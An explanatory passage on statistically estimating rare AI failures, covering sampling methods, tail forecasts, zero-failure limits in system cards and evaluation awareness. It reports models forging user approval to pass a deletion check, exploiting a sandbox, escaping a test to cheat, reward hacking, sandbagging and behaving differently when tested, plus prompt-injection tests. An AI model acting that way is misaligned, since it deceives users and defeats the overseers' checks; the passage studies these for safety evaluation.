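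With about 400 million tokens for each method, Dorman and colleagues could measure probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Their estimates of the lowest probabilities were still rough, and some changed by almost their own value when the researchers doubled the number of steps. The search also exploited the readability formula, and one high-scoring story consisted largely of the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times.

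These methods need a score that rises gradually toward the failure. If a model behaves perfectly until it sees a certain password, all prompts without the password score the same, so the score can't guide the search. Parulekar and Liu's staged method gets a score from the model's internal activity, but it relies on a fitted approximation of that activity and is only as accurate as the fit.

Even with a usable score, a single search can find no failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares several internal signals for guiding a staged search. The estimates mostly fall between 5 and 13 in 100,000, and the stated spread is often larger than the estimate. In some settings, between 2.5% and 5% of searches returned zero.

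### Adding up harmful answers

A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can also avoid random sampling. The probability of an exact answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if a search finds several different harmful answers, the failure rate on that prompt is at least the sum of their probabilities. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* computes this bound with a search that extends the partial answers that look most likely to become harmful, then adds up the probabilities of the answers a judge labels as harmful. If the judge is right, the bound remains valid even when the search misses harmful answers, although it is weaker.

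The paper's new method gives only a lower bound on the rate of harmful answers. One experiment used a prompt asking Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a temperature of 1 and only the ten most likely tokens allowed at each step. After generating 1,000 tokens, the method's search had established a failure rate of at least 4 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, so the Clopper-Pearson method gave an upper limit of 5.2%. The true rate could be anywhere between those figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

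The lower bound proves, without a confidence level, that the failure is possible for that prompt and those settings. But the experiment counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so a refusal that mentioned one would also count. A very small lower bound is not evidence of safety, because the search may have missed more likely harmful answers. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound for the same prompt was about 4 in 10 billion billion, while the upper limit from plain sampling was still 3.8%.

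In principle, the same calculation could give an upper bound. If a tester found harmless complete answers with a combined probability of 99%, the failure rate could be at most 1%. This is impractical for long answers because each exact wording is very unlikely. It works well for a multiple-choice question, where the model's probabilities for the first token cover every option.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

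In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a large deployment's failures from a small evaluation. They started from each query's elicitation probability, their term for the failure rate on that query.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the evaluation.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, find S, the share of queries that score at least as high.
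4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares.
5. To forecast the highest probability among n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to p.

If the highest elicitation probability in an evaluation of 1,000 queries is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%, a line through those two points forecasts a highest probability of 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000. If the highest had been 0.5%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 4.4%. Fitting the line to ten points makes the forecast less sensitive to the highest value but doesn't remove the sensitivity.

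Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries and compared them with those from a simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the measurements. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability of a specific harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
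| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must include some very large misses. The forecasts were too low less often than the log-normal fit (34% of the time, compared with 72%), but a developer who treated the forecast as an upper limit would still have been wrong about one time in three.

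Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, which the researchers could calculate directly. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. For some substances, fewer than ten queries produced any such answers, so they sampled 500 instead. If no answer to any query shows the failure, the method gives no forecast, because the score has no finite value at p = 0.

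The forecast assumes that the evaluation and the deployment draw on the same mix of queries, and that the riskiest queries in the evaluation show the shape of the tail. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of them, in which case its ten highest scores come from ordinary queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of including at least one. If it does, the true highest failure probability is 100%, while the forecast in the earlier example would be 13%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and that their forecasts include no measure of uncertainty.

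Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates that cover any harmful answer. They randomly divided 7,725 reworded requests into two groups, estimated the risk of requests in the evaluation group (30%), and used the results to forecast the worst case in the forecast group (70%). The forecasts were accurate, but the set contained 25 versions of each original request, so nearly every request in the forecast group would have had other versions in the evaluation group. This makes the test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

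### Which results are upper limits

Most of these methods don't provide an upper limit with a known confidence level.

| Method | What it assumes | What it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-miss counting | Near misses become failures at a known rate | An upper limit, if that rate is right |
| Inserted delays | The failure depends on timing | Examples of failures |
| Importance sampling | The altered sample includes every important kind of failure | An estimate |
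| Staged sampling | A score rises gradually toward the failure | An estimate |
| Adding up harmful answers | The judge is right | A guaranteed lower bound |
| Fitting the tail | The riskiest queries continue the same pattern | A forecast |

Importance sampling can provide a guaranteed upper limit if part of the sample comes from the original model. Let λ be that part and q the failure rate of the whole sample. Every harmful answer is at least λ times as likely in the mixed sample as in the original model, so q is at least λp. It follows that

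p ≤ q / λ

Suppose 10% of a sample comes from the original model and none of the 3,000 answers is a failure. The 95% upper limit is then 0.1% on q, the failure rate across the whole sample, and 1% on p, the original model's failure rate. The tester could have got the same limit on p from 300 plain answers, about the number that came from the original model. The other 2,700 answers were a search for failures. A failure among them would have disproved absence, probably much sooner than plain sampling would have, but without one they don't lower the guaranteed limit on p.

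## Published safety evaluations and records from deployment

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model and its test results. Some of the failure rates in these reports are zero or close to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives enough detail to work out upper limits for several of these rates. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 is on general release, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved users.

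### What the zeros support

Several of the tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Anthropic built 110 browser environments, each containing an attack, and ran each one ten times. Fable 5.1 ran in the company's Claude Cowork product, with thinking turned on, effort set to high and the strongest safeguards in place. Anthropic reports only that none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded.

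If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the fact that none succeeded puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 0.27%. Attempts that all failed can't show whether they were independent, but Anthropic also ran the test with the safeguards off. In that test 29 attempts succeeded, all in ten environments, whereas independent successes at that rate would have been spread over about 26 environments. The correlation between attempts in one environment would be about 0.19 even if the 29 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the ten. If that correlation also holds with the safeguards on, the 1,100 attempts provide about as much evidence as 400 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 0.75%.

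Counting each environment as one trial is more cautious. It gives an upper limit of 2.7% on the share of similar environments in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The attacks had previously worked against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

A test of agents that operate a computer's screen used an adaptive attacker, built by the security company Gray Swan and trained on the test scenarios. It made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.07% with an upper limit of 0.22%. The two successes were in different scenarios, so the attacker broke two of the 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each, which is compatible with breaking up to 39% of similar ones. Anthropic describes the result as comparable to that of Claude Opus 5, against which five attempts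 succeeded, because the difference could be noise.

Another test used 300 harmful requests about elections. Through Anthropic's API, 99.67% of the answers were harmless, which matches one harmful answer in 300, and the card gives a margin of error of 0.66 percentage points. On claude.ai, 100% were harmless, and the card gives no margin. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 1%, even though the usual formula for a margin of error gives zero when there are no failures.

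Anthropic also looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A grader model read 500 randomly chosen transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Because Anthropic chose the transcripts at random from a fixed set, the upper limits of 0.6% and 1.0% hold for that set even if many transcripts resemble one another. These limits cover only sandbagging that the grader would notice, and a model that sandbags well would make its failures look like honest mistakes.

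| Test | Failures | Upper limit per trial | Distinct scenarios or prompts | Upper limit per scenario or prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser attacks, safeguards on | 0 of 1,100 | 0.27% | 110 | 2.7% |
| Computer-use attacks | 2 of 2,800 | 0.22% | 14 | 39% |
| Election requests on claude.ai | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 300 | 1.0% |
| Sandbagging, chemistry and biology | 0 of 500 | 0.6% | Not stated | None |
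| Sandbagging, cybersecurity | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | Not stated | None |

A count of zero failures can also cover only part of a system. When a filter judges that a request to Fable 5.1 involves risky cybersecurity work, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In a test of prompt injection during coding, Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded. But Opus 4.8 answered about 95% of the requests, and 9.26% of attack attempts succeeded overall. With a stronger attacker, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 cases Fable 5.1 handled itself, but the overall success rate was 56.87%. A further layer of safeguards reduced the two overall rates to 2.05% and 12.8%.

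Customers get the whole system, so the overall rate is the one that matters to them. The zeros also don't measure how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests that went to Opus 4.8. The filter removed those requests because they looked dangerous, so the rest were not a representative sample.

### A zero with no number of trials

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the user and produced the results of the assistant's actions. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the task, whether the research threatened to replace the model, and whether a user was present. They found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release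 version of Claude Opus 4.5.

The report doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. A judge model flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed some of these and judged all of those to be false alarms, though they could not completely rule out sabotage. Souly and colleagues are suitably modest in describing the result as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage.

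Even a total would need interpretation, because Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. A model that openly refuses hasn't sabotaged anything, but its run doesn't show how it would treat work it accepted. If half of 300 clean runs ended in refusal, only 150 would have tested for hidden sabotage, and the upper limit would be 2% instead of 1%. The model playing the user could also rewind a conversation after a refusal and try another approach, so a single run could contain several related attempts.

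### Absence as a statistical test

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold, p₀, and claims absence only if the trials rule out a true rate of p₀ or higher. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests for this, and corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once.

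Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims, meaning that they had too little chance of supporting a true claim. The election test, for instance, could not support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, even with a perfect score, because a model with exactly that rate would give 300 harmless answers 74% of the time. Kaur's audit of eight safety benchmarks found that all of them were underpowered at 0.1%.

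They also give a sequential version, based on Wald's test, that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This saving is compared with longer fixed-length tests that tolerate some failures, since no stopping rule can reduce the number of clean runs below the minimum in the simple formula.

### From thousands of trials to a billion users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Suppose each of them makes one request a week that could trigger a particular dangerous behaviour. If the model fails one time in a million, that comes to 1,200 failures a week. A test of 3,000 runs would miss a failure that rare 99.7% of the time. A test with no failures would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, which would still allow 1.2 million failures a week.

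Lowering the limit to one failure a week would take 3.6 billion clean trials, as many requests as those users make in three weeks. Most requests, however, are unrelated to any given danger. If only one user in 10,000 makes a relevant request each week, the limit from 3,000 clean runs is 120 failures a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure.

Anthropic's automated audit ran about 4,100 investigations of each model, based on about 2,100 sets of instructions. A behaviour that appeared in none of them could still occur in 0.07% of such investigations, or 0.14% if each set of instructions counts as one trial. Some behaviours are too rare to measure well with any feasible number of investigations, which Anthropic calls "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations, rather than a temporary blind spot".

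Records of real use contain far more trials. Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company, and found some kinds of misbehaviour by Fable 5.1 in less than 0.001% of monitored completions. Since there was at least one case, there must have been more than 100,000 completions. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. If the monitor catches every such action and the completions are independent, finding none in that many completions puts the rate below 0.003%, about 90 times lower than the limit from the browser test.

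The monitoring also found failures that a test designer might not have thought of. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 got past it by quoting an approval that the user had never written.

But a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000 would produce about 120,000 false alarms a week from 1.2 billion requests, and the 1,200 real failures would be hidden among them. Monitors can also miss real failures. In one of thousands of trials in an outside company's test, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to read files it shouldn't have reached. When the company searched its earlier records, it found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same test.

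A more serious escape came to light in July 2026. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get help cheating on the test. One timeline it cites places the first warning weeks earlier, when models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and resumed training, but the models rebuilt their communication channel within days. Seeing no coordination for a day or two after the patch would therefore have been poor evidence that it had worked.

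### Forecasts from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an evaluation that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues built at OpenAI from real ChatGPT conversations, so that the test prompts would be closer to real use.

1. They drew a random sample of users' messages to the current model, keeping the conversation up to that point and removing the rest.
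2. The new model wrote the next answer.
3. An automated audit searched the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grader model measured how often each known kind occurred, and this became the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader measured the rates in real traffic.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. They compared the method with a standard OpenAI evaluation made up of prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the standard evaluation in 7.

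Predicting the rate itself was harder. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A confidence interval wouldn't have shown this error, because it accounts only for chance in the sample. The error came mainly from differences between the live service and the software that regenerated the answers, such as how the model's tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

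The researchers also expected to detect a new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 0.003%. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 conversations without a failure. At that rate, a behaviour would occur 36,000 times a week across 1.2 billion weekly requests. The study left out business customers, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to them.

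### Failures that need a particular condition

Sampling from real traffic helps most with failures that depend on some condition. Let c be the share of trials in which the condition occurs, and f the failure rate when it does. If the model never fails otherwise, its overall failure rate is

p = c × f

If a test never contains the condition, c is zero, so p is zero whatever the value of f. Every rerun will be clean whether or not the model has the behaviour, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many times the test is run. The upper limit is still correct for that test, just as the 4,000 clean runs were accurate for the Java test run on its own, which failed only when run in its suite.

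Suppose a model always fails when a request contains a feature found in one request in 10,000. If it receives 1.2 billion requests a week, it will fail 120,000 times a week. A million test prompts that lack the feature would not reveal this failure. A random sample of about 30,000 real requests would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and accidentally rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic built a test for this behavior in other environments. All its models tried to guess the login details in 100% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 tried more drastic workarounds in about 20%. The model would probably not have guessed in a test that always gave it the password.

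A model could also deliberately keep its failures rare. Anthropic's list of capabilities that could help a model evade safeguards includes "intentionally taking actions very rarely". A model that misbehaved once in 100,000 opportunities would pass a test of 3,000 runs 97% of the time.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can only imitate real use, and Souly and colleagues measured how convincing their imitation was. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. The best was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models recognised scenarios as simulated much more easily when sabotage was possible, often because the stakes were so high.

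Without prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The figure for GPT-5 was zero, but the institute couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning and may have missed mentions there.

More recent models seem to be more aware that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

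Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 43% of runs as tests, whether or not they offer a real opportunity to misbehave. Then only 1,710 of 3,000 clean runs are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate in real use rises from 0.1% to 0.18%. But if the model recognises 99% of the runs that offer a real opportunity, only 30 informative runs remain, and the limit is 9.5%. If it recognises all of them, the runs provide no upper limit.

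*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment which suggests that telling a model a task is part of a benchmark can greatly reduce cheating. On a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The comparison used one task and took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

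Fable 5.2 cheated in almost no runs on most tasks in peralice's own benchmark, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task from outside it. Someone who saw only the benchmark results might have concluded that the problem was gone, as peralice briefly did.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic studied the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1 and found cases where the model judged that its surroundings were fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Such a model may misbehave more often in tests than in deployment. It may also do real damage when it mistakes a real system for a simulation, as happened with the PyPI upload.

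The evaluation by Williams and colleagues takes its prompts from real users, which largely avoids the problem of models suspecting a test. Models showed signs of suspicion about as often in the evaluation as in real traffic. This method works for behaviour that arises in ordinary conversations, but it can't cover situations that no user has yet put a model in.

There is also a theoretical argument that more testing of the same kind can't show that a model lacks a capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model able to notice every difference the evaluator notices can behave exactly like a weaker model. Clean results then put no upper limit on the model's ability unless the evaluator assumes that it is cooperating. Pushing the model harder doesn't help, but an evaluator who can notice more differences might.

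### Test results in a safety case

Because test results aren't enough on their own, some evaluators include them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* shows how to argue that a model is too weak to increase the risk of cyberattacks by an unacceptable amount.

The argument starts by dividing the risk into specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as an unskilled person using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer argues that only the easiest threats need testing, since a model that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. The developer matches each threat with practice tasks that require similar skills, using experts or trial runs to help justify the match. Finally, the developer tests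 the model on the tasks and gives evidence that it was neither sandbagging nor held back by poor tools or prompts.

Clean runs support only that last step, so adding more can't strengthen the others. If an assessor is 90% sure that the tasks represent the threat and, independently, 90% sure that the model was doing its best, they can't be more than 81% sure of the whole argument, even after a million failed attempts. The template does have one advantage over simple repetition, because consistent failure on easy tasks is evidence about harder ones, while a run of harmless answers doesn't show how close the model came to a harmful one.

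The AI Security Institute expects the argument to weaken as models approach the danger level, when doubts about the tasks and sandbagging matter more. Anthropic has already had this difficulty with Mythos 5.1. A version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored close to the maximum in simulated political manipulation campaigns. Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive, since it could neither rule out the higher of its two danger levels nor confirm that the model had reached it, because the targets were simulated people.

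Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a similar structure for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Its alignment tests support only one of four arguments that severe, widespread misalignment has not gone unnoticed. The others draw on experience with earlier models, on experiments with deliberately harmful training, and on how the company trained these models. The report makes a separate argument about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and lists among its limitations the possibility that this kind is harder to find than expected. After the few incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", despite a great many transcripts without failures.

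The institute's template sets no number of trials. Setting one would be difficult because the number depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the template leaves open. CSIS lists six things that an evaluation of dangerous capabilities should measure, and the number of trials isn't among them, though it does ask government agencies to require repeated evaluations and incident reports for the systems they buy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".
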